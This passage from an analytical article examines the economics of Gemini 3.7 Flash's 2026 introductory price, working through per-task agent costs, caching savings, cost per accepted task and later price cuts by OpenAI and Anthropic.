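A fourth rival, GPT-5.6 Luna, is missing from the table. Google had included it in July's comparison for 3.6 Flash, but after OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, Google compared its new model with the larger Terra instead. The switch is arguably reasonable, since Terra's index score of 57 is closer to 3.7 Flash's than Luna's score of 52, which Willison mentions. But Luna had solved 67% of the DeepSWE tasks in July's table, slightly more than 3.7 Flash did in August's. Readers of the August table therefore can't see that a cheaper model did at least as well on one of the benchmarks in Google's announcement.

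### Why the bill fell by less than the price

At high thinking, Gemini 3.7 Flash cost $0.40 per task, 30% less than 3.6 Flash. This implies that 3.7 Flash needs more tokens only if Artificial Analysis used the older model's original price, which it almost certainly did. A 30% saving implies that 3.6 Flash cost about $0.57 per task. In July, Artificial Analysis had put that cost at $0.50, using the original price of $1.50/$7.50. On 30 July, it revised how it calculates cost per task, which it said raised the estimates slightly. On 6 August, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to version 4.1.1 of the index, with an updated customer-service benchmark and new grading models. Together these changes could plausibly have raised the figure from $0.50 to $0.57. They couldn't explain the figure if it were based on the discounted price, because the cost at the original price would then be $1.14, more than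 twice the July figure.

At the discounted price, 3.6 Flash would cost half of $0.57, or about $0.29 per task. Gemini 3.7 Flash costs $0.40, so at equal token prices it is about 40% more expensive per task than 3.6 Flash.

A September statement by Artificial Analysis suggests a smaller difference. When Gemini 3.8 Flash came out, the firm reported that the model cost $0.24 per task at low thinking, 30% less than 3.6 Flash. That implies about $0.34 for 3.6 Flash, which must be the discounted figure because it is far below the $0.50 measured in July. If so, 3.7 Flash is only about 17% more expensive than 3.6 Flash.

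The two statements used the same version of the index, since Artificial Analysis (2026) didn't introduce version 4.2 until 4 September, and the gap is too large to come from rounding. The gap may exist because the firm lowered its estimate of how much of 3.6 Flash's input comes from the cache, a figure it keeps updating for each model. A lower estimate would have raised the model's cost without any change in the tokens it used.

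3.7 Flash costs between 17% and 40% more per task at equal token prices. I think the upper end is more likely, because the August statement compares the two models directly and its figure for 3.6 Flash is closer to July's. The September figure implies a cost of $0.69 at the original price, 37% more than in July, which is hard to reconcile with a revision that raised estimates "slightly".

Output explains part of the increase. Artificial Analysis reports that 3.8 Flash used 48,000 output tokens per task, 30% more than 3.7 Flash, which puts 3.7 Flash at about 37,000. We can estimate the number for 3.6 Flash from its time per task in July, because Artificial Analysis calculates that time by dividing output tokens by speed. At 304 tokens a second for 1.3 minutes, 3.6 Flash generated about 24,000 tokens. (The same method gives 12,600 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, close to the published 13,000.)

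The additional 13,000 tokens cost about five cents at $3.75 per million. That would be nearly all of the cost difference between the models if 3.6 Flash costs $0.34, but less than half if it costs $0.29. In the second case, spending on input must have risen too, probably because the new model took more turns. Google says 3.7 Flash "thinks more diligently" and puts more effort into planning and tool calls, which would fit either case.

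The higher cost applies only at high thinking. The table compares each level of 3.7 Flash with 3.6 Flash at high thinking. The ranges come from the two estimates for 3.6 Flash, and the cost at low thinking is from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.7 Flash vs GPT-5.6 Terra*.

| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Index score | Cost per task | Against 3.6 Flash at its original price | Against 3.6 Flash at the discounted price |
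|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 56 | $0.40 | 30–42% less | 17–40% more |
| Medium | 53 | $0.26 | 54–62% less | 9–24% less |
| Low | 51 | $0.16 | 72–77% less | 44–53% less |

At medium thinking, which is the default, 3.7 Flash scored a point higher than 3.6 Flash had at high thinking and cost less than half as much as 3.6 Flash at its original price. A business that was satisfied with 3.6 Flash could therefore have saved *more* than 50% by upgrading, as long as it also turned the thinking down. (3.6 Flash is presumably cheaper at its own lower levels too, but with lower scores.)

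Even at high thinking, the extra tokens may be worth their cost, because a business pays for failed attempts as well as successful ones. Suppose each attempt costs 40% more with 3.7 Flash than with 3.6 Flash at the same token prices. Each solved task on DeepSWE, where the new model succeeds a third more often, would then cost about 5% more, and each completed workflow on AutomationBench would cost about 22% less. These figures are rough because the 40% comes from a different set of tasks, but they suggest that upgrading added little to the cost of difficult programming and saved money on office workflows. For simple tasks that 3.6 Flash already did reliably, high thinking would mostly have wasted money.

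Flash's price advantage over Terra is also much smaller per task than per token. Artificial Analysis' blended price, an average over the different kinds of token, is $0.60 per million tokens for 3.7 Flash and $1.70 for Terra, so Flash costs about a third as much per token. At their highest thinking levels, Flash costs $0.40 per task and Terra $0.53, so Flash costs about three quarters as much per task.

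### Why Google offered the discount

Google says in its launch post that the price and the better performance let customers "scale production-ready agents cost effectively", and in *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (2026) it invites them to "build better agents at a lower cost". Neither statement explains why the discount ends after four and a half months or why it includes 3.6 Flash.

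OpenAI justified its July cuts partly by saying its models had become cheaper to run. Google didn't make that argument in its launch post, and it kept the standard price of 3.7 Flash at $1.50/$7.50. If its costs had halved, Google would probably have cut the price permanently, so the discount looks more like a promotion.

The Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经) compares the offer to a half-price trial voucher in *DeepSeek涨价，谷歌降价* (2026). It argues that Google wants to make it cheaper for developers to try Flash and move to it, so that Flash becomes the default model for agents. One developer it quotes found $0.75 for input almost absurdly cheap for an agent model and was pleased to load a whole codebase without ruining the budget. Another thought the price mattered less than whether the model could get through hundreds of steps without going off course unnoticed.

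The best evidence for this explanation is that, at the standard price, a task at high thinking would have cost $0.80 on 3.7 Flash, compared with $0.40 on Muse Spark 1.2 and $0.53 on Terra, which both scored a point higher. Google could still have sold the model on speed, where it was well ahead, but would have struggled to present it as a cheap way to run agents. The discount on 3.6 Flash also fits, because that model had the same problem with Luna and DeepSeek. OpenAI had cut its prices two weeks earlier, and Anthropic had cancelled its planned increase on 10 August. This doesn't prove Google's motive, but competition for developers explains both the size of the discount and the models it covers.

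The idea that Google was replying to Grok 4.6, which SpaceXAI had released the day before, has less support. It is the headline of *Token半价！谷歌新模型Gemini 3.7 Flash闪击马斯克Grok*, from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), which describes the launch as a lightning strike on Grok. The article cites a 3D-modelling demonstration that cost $1.46 with Flash and $11.22 with Grok. That is one example, and the index shows a much smaller difference. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.7 Flash vs Grok 4.6*, Grok scored 52 for $0.25 per task at low thinking, while Flash scored 53 for $0.26 at medium. Grok's top score was 61, five points above Flash's.

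The timing is also only weak evidence that Google was responding to Grok 4.6. Artificial Analysis had already tested 3.7 Flash at all three thinking levels before the release, so Google must have been preparing the launch before Grok 4.6 came out. Google could have settled the price or the date at the last minute, but the 3.7 Flash model card doesn't compare the model with any version of Grok.

Other commentators connected the launch to the delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro, a larger model that Google had said in May was already in use inside the company and would come out the following month. It still hadn't come out by August, and Axios' *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model* (2026) noted that Google still trailed Anthropic and OpenAI at the frontier. QbitAI argued that Google was releasing one Flash model after another because it had no flagship to show. Yicai also mentioned a rumour, on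 which Google hadn't commented, that the company was giving up on very large models to concentrate on cheaper ones.

The delay is well documented. Kanchwala cites Bloomberg's reporting that Google held the model back to improve its coding and that investors were worried. The rumour is harder to believe, because Sundar Pichai said in July that Google was already putting significant computing resources into training Gemini 4. He also said Google would release models more quickly, which would explain a new Flash after three weeks whether or not 3.5 Pro was late. The delay may well have made Google keener to announce something, but there is no direct evidence that it affected the price.

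QbitAI also saw the price as Koray Kavukcuoglu's first move as the new head of daily management at Google DeepMind. Demis Hassabis had handed him that role a week before the launch, and QbitAI reports that Kavukcuoglu decided when and how to release the model. It offers no evidence that he chose the discount, or that Hassabis would have priced the model differently.

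## What the lower rate meant for businesses building agents

The introductory price of Gemini 3.7 Flash halves the cost of running any agent whose token use stays the same. A 40-turn task costs about $0.36 instead of $0.72 with perfect caching, and $2.14 instead of $4.28 with none. Good caching therefore saves more than the discount does, and it will still work in January, after the introductory price ends. The discount made the most difference to agents whose work was worth only slightly more than it cost, and those agents are also the most likely to become unprofitable when the price doubles. These figures come from the price list because no named company seems to have published its own costs with the model.

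### The cost of one agent task

Take an agent that fixes a bug in a company's software. It starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and code, and it needs 40 turns. On each turn it generates 500 tokens, including thinking, and gets back 2,000 tokens of tool results, such as the contents of a file or the output of a test. Both go into the history, so the input grows by 2,500 tokens a turn, from 20,000 on the first turn to 117,500 on the last. The total input is

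40 × 20,000 + 2,500 × (0 + 1 + … + 39) = 2,750,000 tokens.

Only 117,500 of these tokens are new. The other 2,632,500 are text that the model has already processed on an earlier turn.

| | Tokens | No caching, to 31 December 2026 | Every reread cached, to 31 December 2026 | No caching, from 1 January 2027 | Every reread cached, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 117,500 | $0.09 | $0.09 | $0.18 | $0.18 |
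| Reread input | 2,632,500 | $1.97 | $0.20 | $3.95 | $0.39 |
| Output | 20,000 | $0.08 | $0.08 | $0.15 | $0.15 |
| Total | 2,770,000 | $2.14 | $0.36 | $4.28 | $0.72 |

(The rows don't quite add up to the totals because of rounding.) A business that runs 10,000 of these tasks a month with full caching pays about $3,600 a month through December and about $7,200 after that.

Rereads make up 95% of the tokens but only 55% of the bill with caching. Woolf puts cache reads at 96 to 99% of "total token expenditure" in coding agents, which is close to their share of the tokens here but much higher than their share of the cost. New input and output still make up almost half of this bill, so reducing them can also save money.

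### Caching and the discount

Caching every reread cuts the cost of the task by 83%, compared with 50% for the discount. At January's price, the task will cost $0.72 with full caching, a third of what it costs at the introductory price without caching.

This comparison depends on how often rereads hit the cache. The next table shows the cost of the same task when only some of them do.

| Share of rereads that hit the cache | To 31 December 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
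|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.36 | $0.72 |
| 90% | $0.54 | $1.08 |
| 60% | $1.07 | $2.14 |
| 0% | $2.14 | $4.28 |

Caching saves more than the discount only if at least 60% of rereads hit the cache. Woolf estimates that coding agents hit it 90 to 100% of the time, depending on the provider. The bill is 50% higher at a 90% hit rate than at 100%, because each token that misses the cache costs ten times as much as one that hits.

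An experiment with an older Gemini model found smaller savings. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that answered research questions by searching the web, starting from a 10,000-token prompt. Each model ran 40 sessions with the provider's ordinary caching and 40 with caching blocked. Caching cut the cost by 79% for GPT-5.2 and 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only by 38% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini may have missed the cache more often or spent more of its budget on output. The experiment didn't measure the hit rate for 3.7 Flash, so a Flash customer would need to check the cached-token counts in its own logs before relying on the $0.36 figure.

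Lumer and colleagues blocked the cache by putting a unique identifier at the start of each prompt. Developers sometimes do this by accident when they put a timestamp or a user's name in the first line of the instructions. If that line changes on every turn, the 40-turn task costs $2.14 instead of $0.36. Changing the agent's list of tools partway through a task can also block the cache.

Developers who want certainty can store text in the cache themselves. Google's *Context caching* promises savings for this "explicit" caching but not for the automatic kind. Storing the 20,000 starting tokens guarantees a saving of about $0.53 on the uncached cost of $2.14, for a storage fee of one cent an hour. Savings on the rest of the history still depend on the automatic cache.

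### The same task on Luna and Sonnet 5

The table below gives the cost of the fully cached task with two rival models at their August 2026 prices, assuming each model uses the same tokens. It excludes cache storage fees.

| Model | Input/cached input/output | Cost of the task | 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20/$0.02/$1.20 | $0.10 | $1,000 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, to 31 December 2026 | $0.75/$0.075/$3.75 | $0.36 | $3,600 |
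| Gemini 3.7 Flash, from 1 January 2027 | $1.50/$0.15/$7.50 | $0.72 | $7,200 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $2.00/$0.20/$10.00 | $0.96 | $9,600 |

Cache-writing fees make little difference if each token is written to the cache once. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* lists cache writes at 1.25 times the input price. Anthropic's October 2025 documentation lists the same multiplier for text cached for five minutes and double the input price for text cached for an hour. At the 1.25 multiplier, Luna's cost rises by less than a cent and Sonnet 5's rises to $1.02.

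The fees matter more if the provider keeps writing the same text to the cache. In *GPT-5.6 Luna costs ~96% more than GPT-5.4 mini*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer compared the two models on the same six-turn conversation. About 70% of Luna's input counted as cache writes, and Luna cost almost twice as much as the older model although it used fewer tokens. The developer asked whether they had read the bill correctly. OpenAI's documentation supports the calculation, since OpenAI charges each input token at one of three rates: uncached, cached or cache-write. The test used July's prices, and Luna's price has since fallen 80%. But if 70% of the input in our 40-turn task counted as cache writes, Luna would cost $0.52 even at August's prices, more than Flash with a perfect cache.

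OpenAI also doubles Luna's input price and adds 50% to its output price for any request with more than 272,000 input tokens. The agent in our example would pass that threshold on turn 102, so the surcharge doesn't affect a 40-turn task.

The bigger problem with the table is that it assumes equal token counts, when models split text differently, think for different lengths of time and take different numbers of turns. This assumption probably understates Sonnet 5's cost, given its new tokenizer. At the low thinking setting, Artificial Analysis puts GPT-5.6 Terra at $0.10 per task and 3.7 Flash at $0.16, although Terra's tokens cost more than twice as much.

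Token use is hard to predict even for a single model. Bai and colleagues found that one run of a programming task could use up to 30 times as many tokens as another run of the same task with the same model. When they asked the models to estimate their token use before starting, the estimates were almost always too low, and their correlation with actual use was at best 0.39. A business can therefore budget for the average cost over thousands of tasks but can't reliably predict the cost of a single task.

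### Cost per accepted task

Cost per accepted task is total spending, including failed attempts, divided by the number of tasks that pass the business's check, such as automated tests or human review. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defines a similar measure as the cost of one attempt divided by the probability that it succeeds. An agent that costs $0.36 an attempt and passes 60% of the time needs, on average, 1.67 attempts and $0.60 per accepted task.

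A model with more expensive tokens can cost less per accepted task if it succeeds more often. Suppose that Flash passes 60% of a company's tasks and Sonnet 5 passes 85%, and that both use the tokens in our example. Until the end of December, an accepted task costs $0.60 with Flash and $1.13 with Sonnet. From January, the cost with Flash rises to $1.20, which makes Sonnet cheaper per accepted task even though its tokens still cost a third more. In general, Sonnet has to succeed 2.7 times as often as Flash to match its cost per accepted task at the introductory price, but only 1.3 times as often from January.

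These success rates are invented, and a more expensive model isn't always more reliable. In Google DeepMind's comparisons, Sonnet 5 solved fewer of the DeepSWE programming tasks than Luna or 3.7 Flash. With the DeepSWE success rates and our token counts, an accepted task would cost $0.15 with Luna, $0.55 with Flash and $1.79 with Sonnet.

Erol and colleagues found that, among models from 2024 and early 2025, a model with a lower price sometimes cost more per correct answer. They calculated the expected cost of a correct answer when a buyer can use either the model or a human expert. For adding two-digit numbers, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cost about 350 times as much as the small GPT-4o mini. For problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, o1 cost $2.85 and GPT-4o mini cost $14.67, because buyers using GPT-4o mini had to fall back on the expert so often.

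So far this counts only tokens, but somebody usually has to notice a failure and deal with it. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, a July research note from the investment-data firm PitchBook, sets that cost at $17, or about ten minutes of a worker's time. If an attempt succeeds with probability p,

cost per accepted task = (cost of an attempt + $17 × (1 − p)) / p.

Rolfes applies this to an uncached task with 60,000 input and 12,000 output tokens. Claude Opus 4.8, a large Anthropic model, costs $0.60 an attempt, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 costs about $0.13. If only token costs counted, Opus would have to succeed nearly five times as often to be cheaper. With the $17 included, Opus costs $2.56 per accepted task at a 90% success rate, and Muse Spark costs $5.83 at 75%. Muse Spark would need a success rate of 87.6% to match Opus's cost per accepted task.

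Rolfes assumed the success rates, so this isn't evidence that Opus is the better buy. Rolfes puts the cost of a failure near zero for drafting and internal search, and in the hundreds of dollars for a wrong answer that reaches a customer or a regulator. The calculation does show how the break-even cost of a failure depends on the gap in reliability. Opus is cheaper once a failure costs more than $2.24 if the gap is 15 percentage points, or more than $7.93 if the gap is five points.

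The same formula gives the value of the Flash discount when people have to clean up after the agent. For our cached 40-turn task at a 75% success rate, halving the price saves $0.48 per accepted task, while raising the success rate to 77% at the standard price would save $0.61. A two-point difference on a business's own tests therefore matters more than the discount when failures are expensive, but the discount matters much more when failures cost almost nothing.

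### Why retries help less than the formula suggests

Dividing by the success rate assumes that attempts are independent, so a task that has failed once is as likely as any other to pass the next time. Rolfes points out that failures in real use are correlated, because a model that misunderstands a task tends to misunderstand it again. The formula therefore understates the cost of unreliable models.

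Suppose an agent passes 75% of its tasks on the first attempt and can try each one up to three times. If the attempts are independent, 98% of the tasks eventually pass, with an average of 1.33 attempts per accepted task. If the agent fails the same quarter of the tasks every time, the pass rate stays at 75%, and the average rises to two attempts per accepted task because the agent uses all three attempts on each task it fails. At Flash's introductory price, an accepted task costs $0.48 in the first case and $0.72 in the second. Most real agents are probably somewhere in between.

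Bai and colleagues' results suggest that outcomes on the same task are strongly correlated, even between different models. Of their 500 programming tasks, all eight models solved 230 and all eight failed 100. Most models also used more tokens on the tasks that all eight failed, probably because they couldn't detect that they were stuck. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2. A business can avoid assuming that attempts are independent by dividing its actual spending, including retries, by the number of accepted tasks.

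More turns also don't reliably improve the result. Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each task by cost and found that success rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest, then levelled off. In the most expensive runs, the agents kept opening and editing the same files. A spending limit on each task would probably cut off many of these runs without losing many successes.

### Long runs

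A developer quoted by Yicai (第一财经) cared less about the price than about reliability over hundreds of steps, which is harder to achieve. If an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, it has a 74% chance of completing 300 steps correctly. At 99.5% per step, the chance falls to 22%. Real agents recover from many errors, for example by reading a failed test and trying again, so these figures are too pessimistic for mistakes the agent can see. They are more realistic for mistakes that nothing in the run would reveal.

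Long runs are expensive even at the introductory price. A 300-turn task costs $9.94 at the same 2,500 tokens per turn, assuming every reread is cached and nothing shortens the history. A wrong decision at turn 50 can waste most of that money.

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that 3.7 Flash scored eight points higher than 3.6 Flash on Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line, and three points higher on a simulation of customer service at a bank. But by Google's own figures, it still failed about seven in ten of the business workflows in AutomationBench, too many for a business to leave it unsupervised.

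### The argument over a temporary price

Google argues that customers can now afford to run more agents. That depends on reliability as well as price, and Google claims that 3.7 Flash needs less supervision and fewer retries than 3.6 Flash. The analyst firm Constellation Research thought the price was more important than the benchmarks, because businesses were worried about their AI budgets.

There is very little customer evidence for or against this claim. Google's launch post mentions early feedback that 3.7 Flash was significantly better than 3.6 Flash at a low cost, but doesn't name a customer or give a figure. Google moved Spark, its personal agent for subscribers, to the new model on launch day. It hasn't published what Spark costs to run, and its internal costs don't depend on the price list. To test the claim, a company would need to publish its total bill and number of accepted tasks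 before and after the change, preferably with the cache hit rate.

In our example, the discount makes it profitable to automate tasks worth between $0.36 and $0.72 to the business. A task worth $0.50 makes 14 cents in December and loses 22 cents in January. Tasks worth more than $0.72 were already worth automating at the standard price, but the discount makes them more profitable.

Trials also get cheaper, but the saving is small. If a developer tests an agent four times on each of 500 cached tasks, the tokens cost $721 at the introductory price and $1,442 at the standard price. At Rolfes's rate of $17 for ten minutes, the $721 saved would pay for about seven hours of a worker's time. Setting up the tests and reading the results would often take longer.

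TinyFish, which builds web agents, argues that the discount subsidizes developers during the months when they design their agents. Developers decide with a particular cost in mind how many turns an agent may take, how often it may retry, how often to check its work and which jobs to automate. Once the system is running, they rarely redesign it when the price changes. TinyFish also notes that Google gave 3.6 Flash the same discount, so developers moved to 3.7 Flash for its abilities and took on the January increase with it.

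In the worked task, $0.72 pays for 40 turns with full caching at the standard price. At the introductory price it pays for 64 turns, less than double, because later turns have more history to reread. A developer who used the whole discount to lengthen the agent's runs would pay about $1.43 per task in January, double the original budget. A developer who kept the 40 turns and got used to paying $0.36 would have to finish the task in 23 turns to pay the same in January.

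This seems to describe the risk correctly, but TinyFish offers no data on how often developers leave such settings unchanged. Turn and retry limits are usually numbers in a program, and Google published the end date with the price, so a careful developer could have set the limits using the January rate from the start. Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 5's introductory price permanent three weeks before 31 August, the date on which TinyFish says it expired. An introductory price can therefore last, although a business would be unwise to budget for that.

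### Switching to another model

The subsidy argument is weaker if a business can easily move its agent to a cheaper model when the price rises. Many developers use gateways, services that pass requests to models from many providers through a single interface. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* analyses seven months of requests from more than 200,000 teams, up to April 2026. It gives the average number of models to which a team sent at least 100 requests that month:

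| Requests per month | Models in regular use |
|---|---|
| 1,000–10,000 | 3 |
| 10,000–100,000 | 5 |
| 100,000–1 million | 8 |
| 1–10 million | 18 |
| Over 10 million | 35 |

A business that runs our 40-turn task 10,000 times a month makes 400,000 requests, and a typical team with that volume uses about eight models. Vercel says that for the largest teams, switching providers is more like changing a setting than moving to a new supplier. Woolf similarly says that trying another company's model in a coding agent can take one click. Vercel also found that 3.5% of requests succeeded only after the gateway responded to an error, rate limit or timeout by sending them to an alternative.

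Vercel's customers chose a gateway that makes switching models easy, so they probably switch more than businesses in general. The 35 models also aren't necessarily interchangeable. Vercel describes systems in which one model sorts requests, another does the difficult reasoning and a third reads screenshots. Its clearest example of fast switching is from older to newer versions of Claude Sonnet, which is easier than moving to another company's model.

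Blake (2026), in *Machine Learning Costs Rise as Google Speeds Gemini Flash*, argues that three Flash models in six weeks created extra work for teams that build on the API. One reason is that 3.7 Flash dropped support for custom values of "temperature", a setting that controls how random the output is. Removing the setting is quick, but checking that the agent still behaves properly without it takes longer. Switching to Sonnet 5 wouldn't avoid this, because Sonnet 5 had dropped the same setting in June.

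The tokens for such a check are cheap, at about $200 to run the 2,000-task test above on Luna. If Luna passed, even an agent that had grown to 60 turns would cost $0.18 per task there, half the price of the 40-turn agent on discounted Flash. So the discount probably did little to lock large teams into Google if they had good tests and already used several models. TinyFish's argument applies better to a small team that adjusted its prompts to Flash by trial and error and can't automatically test whether another model does the job as well.

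### Fixed-price contracts

A business that has promised its own customers a price can't easily pass on the increase. Enterprise DNA's *Google locks Gemini 3.8 Flash pricing through year-end, then doubles it* gives the example of an agency whose client workflow costs $500 a month to run. From January it will cost about $1,000, which can wipe out the profit on a 12-month contract. The article is about the September model, which has the same introductory and standard prices as Gemini 3.7 Flash.

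For a contract that started on 1 September 2026, the agency pays $500 a month for four months and $1,000 a month for eight. That comes to $10,000, though it may have expected to pay $6,000. If it charges the client $800 a month, an expected profit of $3,600 becomes a loss of $400. An earlier start would reduce the loss because more of the contract would fall within the discount.

Enterprise DNA advises agencies to charge for model usage separately from their own work, or to include a clause that lets them review the price. It also suggests asking software suppliers whether their products use Gemini, since suppliers could pass on the increase. An agency whose signed contract has no review clause can still improve its caching or, if the contract doesn't specify a model, move the work to a cheaper one.

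### Gartner's forecast

Four days after the launch of 3.7 Flash, the research firm Gartner (2026) forecast that the cost of running models for each agentic workflow would rise more than fivefold through 2028. Gartner expects tokens to keep getting cheaper, but argues that this encourages companies to use more powerful models and give agents longer, more complicated jobs, which raises costs faster than falling prices reduce them. It calls this the "Inference Paradox". For example, it estimates that giving a task to an agent with a reasoning model costs the provider at least five times as much as a basic chatbot exchange.

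Gartner's announcement doesn't give a starting cost or explain how it calculated the increase, so the figure is hard to check. It is plausible, though, because an agent's costs grow quickly with the length of its runs. At constant prices, our task would become five times as expensive if it grew from 40 turns to about 115. If token prices halved, it would have to grow to about 170 turns for the same increase. Runs could easily get that much longer in two years, and more expensive models would raise the cost further.

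A 115-turn task would presumably accomplish more than a 40-turn task, so the forecast doesn't mean that the same work will cost five times as much, and a business might be happy to pay for the longer task. Gartner is concerned that the extra value is less predictable than the extra cost. The same problem weakens TinyFish's example of the developer who lets an agent run longer because tokens are cheap.

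Will Sommer, an analyst at Gartner, recommends combining several models and keeping the expensive ones for complex tasks. If Luna could handle half of the 10,000 tasks in our example, the January bill would be about $4,100 instead of $7,200.

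## Price cuts by rivals from late August to November 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic made their main models much cheaper in the seven weeks after Google's cut. By the end of September, a typical agent task cost about 72% less on OpenAI's Sol line than it had in July, and about 42% less on Anthropic's Opus line. Google's cut probably caused little or none of this. The average price businesses paid had been falling since the spring, and OpenAI had cut Luna's price by 80% two weeks before Google's cut. The later cuts look like competition between OpenAI and Anthropic, with cheap open-weight models putting pressure on both.

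### The cuts in order

All prices in the table except Google's come from Woolf. The last column gives the cost of the 40-turn task from the previous section, assuming that every model uses the same number of tokens and that every reread hits the cache. It leaves out fees for writing to the cache. The rows in italics are for comparison.

| Date (2026) | Model | Input/output | Cached input | 40-turn task |
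|---|---|---|---|---|
| *26 June* | *GPT-5.6 Sol* | *$5.00/$30.00* | *$0.50* | *$2.50* |
| *24 July* | *Claude Opus 5* | *$5.00/$25.00* | *$0.50* | *$2.40* |
| *13 August* | *Gemini 3.7 Flash, introductory price* | *$0.75/$3.75* | *$0.075* | *$0.36* |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, for three months | $4.00/$20.00 | $0.40 | $1.92 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | $10.00/$50.00 | $0.25 | $2.83 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | $10.00/$50.00 | $1.00 | $4.81 |
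| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | $2.00/$10.00 | $0.20 | $0.96 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10/$0.50 | $0.01 | $0.05 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00/$20.00 | $0.20 | $1.40 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00/$10.00 | $0.10 | $0.70 |

OpenAI's August offer cut Sol's input price by a fifth and its output price by a third. It was meant to last three months, but after one month OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol at half the discounted price. Woolf calls GPT-6 Sol a dud. A week later, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-6.1 Sol, which had the same input and output prices and half the cached rate. Woolf found the new model comparable to GPT-6 Astra, the flagship launched at $10/$50 less than four weeks before. If this one developer's opinion is right, the price of flagship-level work at OpenAI fell by 80% within the month.

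Anthropic first cut its price for cached input. Its premium model, Claude Fable 5.1, cost the same $10/$50 as Fable 5, but cached input fell from $1.00 to $0.25. Woolf estimates that this made the model 70 to 75% cheaper to use, but the 40-turn task costs only 41% less, because cached input made up just over half of its cost before the cut. The estimate is closer for very long runs, such as a 300-turn task, which would cost 66% less.

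With Opus 5.5, Anthropic cut input and output prices by 20% and the cached rate by 60%. Anthropic claims that the model costs around 40% less to run than Opus 5 (Nolan, 2026, *What AI slowdown?*), which agrees with the table.

The task costs $0.70 on GPT-6.1 Sol, or $0.76 if OpenAI charges as much extra for cache writes as it did with GPT-5.6 Luna. Gemini 3.7 Flash costs half as much until January, when its price for the task rises to $0.72. From then on, a business could use Sol, the larger model, for about the same money, unless Sol uses more tokens.

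### The models closest to Flash

GPT-6 Luna is a more direct rival. Its input price is 50% lower than its predecessor's and its output price is 58% lower. Its input price is also a tenth of what OpenAI charged for the first Luna in June. Gemini 3.7 Flash costs exactly 7.5 times as much as GPT-6 Luna for input, cached input and output, so the ratio holds for any mix of tokens. The ratio will rise to 15 in January. At that point, Flash would be hard to justify except for work where Luna often fails and failures are expensive.

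Anthropic had no model at that end of the market. Its cheapest in July, Claude Haiku 4.5, cost just over two-thirds of the average price per token on Vercel's AI gateway. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano at a sixth of the average and DeepSeek V4 Flash at a sixteenth. On 22 September Anthropic said that Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 would follow in the coming weeks. The data company Databricks publishes an index of the models that thousands of enterprises use through its gateway. On 2 November the index included Sonnet 5.5 but not Haiku 5.5, which either hadn't come out or had few users there.

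The same list shows two new open-weight models in Flash's class in use, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash, which comes from the Chinese company Z.ai. DeepSeek updated its model again in October. For Meta and SpaceXAI, the comparison still uses August prices, which were $1.25/$4.25 for Muse Spark 1.2 and $2/$6 for Grok 4.6. GPT-6 Sol matched Grok's input price in September, so Grok was then cheaper only for output.

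### Whether Google's cut prompted the others

OpenAI's cut of 21 August, which came eight days after Gemini 3.7 Flash, is the one most likely to have been a response to Google. 央视财经's *OpenAI降价了海外AI大模型掀起降价潮* (2026), a report from the finance channel of China's state broadcaster, describes the two cuts as part of the same wave but doesn't say that one caused the other. It cites American media that attributed the cuts to the open models and low prices of Chinese companies.

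Sol also had closer rivals than Flash. Grok 4.6 had about the same index score as Sol at a much lower price, and Claude Opus 5 had been cheaper than Sol for output since July. Either was a better reason to cut Sol's price than Flash, a mid-priced model that scored several points lower.

Woolf sees the whole sequence as tit-for-tat between OpenAI and Anthropic, and the prices fit this well. The August discount put Sol exactly a fifth below Opus 5 for both input and output. Anthropic then priced Opus 5.5 at $4/$20, the same as the discounted Sol, and set its cached rate at 5% of the input rate. A week later OpenAI lowered the cached rate for GPT-6.1 Sol to 5% as well. The releases of 22 September are weaker evidence because they came within hours of each other. Neither company could have been responding to the other's price unless it knew that price in advance or changed its own at the last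 minute.

Google's cut left cached input at 10% of the input rate, while OpenAI and Anthropic later cut their cached rates by more than their other rates. If they were copying anyone in this, it was more likely DeepSeek, which had charged 2% of its input rate for cached input since April.

Anthropic also had its own reason to make Fable cheaper. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports Vercel's figures for August, when Fable 5's share of spending on the company's gateway fell from 13.2% to 4.9%. Nine in ten teams using it cut back, and more of them moved to Opus 5 than to any other model. The lower cached rate doesn't seem to have reversed this quickly. In its first 12 days, GPT-6 Astra took 7.7% of the gateway's spending, about twice Fable 5.1's share, and twice as many teams used it.

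There is better evidence that rivals influenced Google than the reverse. Vercel reports that Google's share of tokens on the gateway fell from nearly 40% in April to 24.0% in June and 10.7% in July. Total volume grew 59% in July, so the number of tokens Google handled must have fallen by about 29% that month. DeepSeek gained most of the share that Google lost. If Google saw a similar decline across its own customers, it had a strong reason to discount Flash in August.

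OpenAI and Anthropic were also competing for different customers from Google's. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that in June Google handled 57% of the gateway's tokens for personal assistants and 54% of those for education, but less than 2% of those for coding agents. Coding was the gateway's largest use by tokens, and Anthropic collected more than 80% of the spending on it in July. A cheaper Flash threatened little of that revenue. The threat might have grown later, since Google was selling 3.7 Flash as a model for agents, but OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to respond before they lost those customers.

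### What businesses paid

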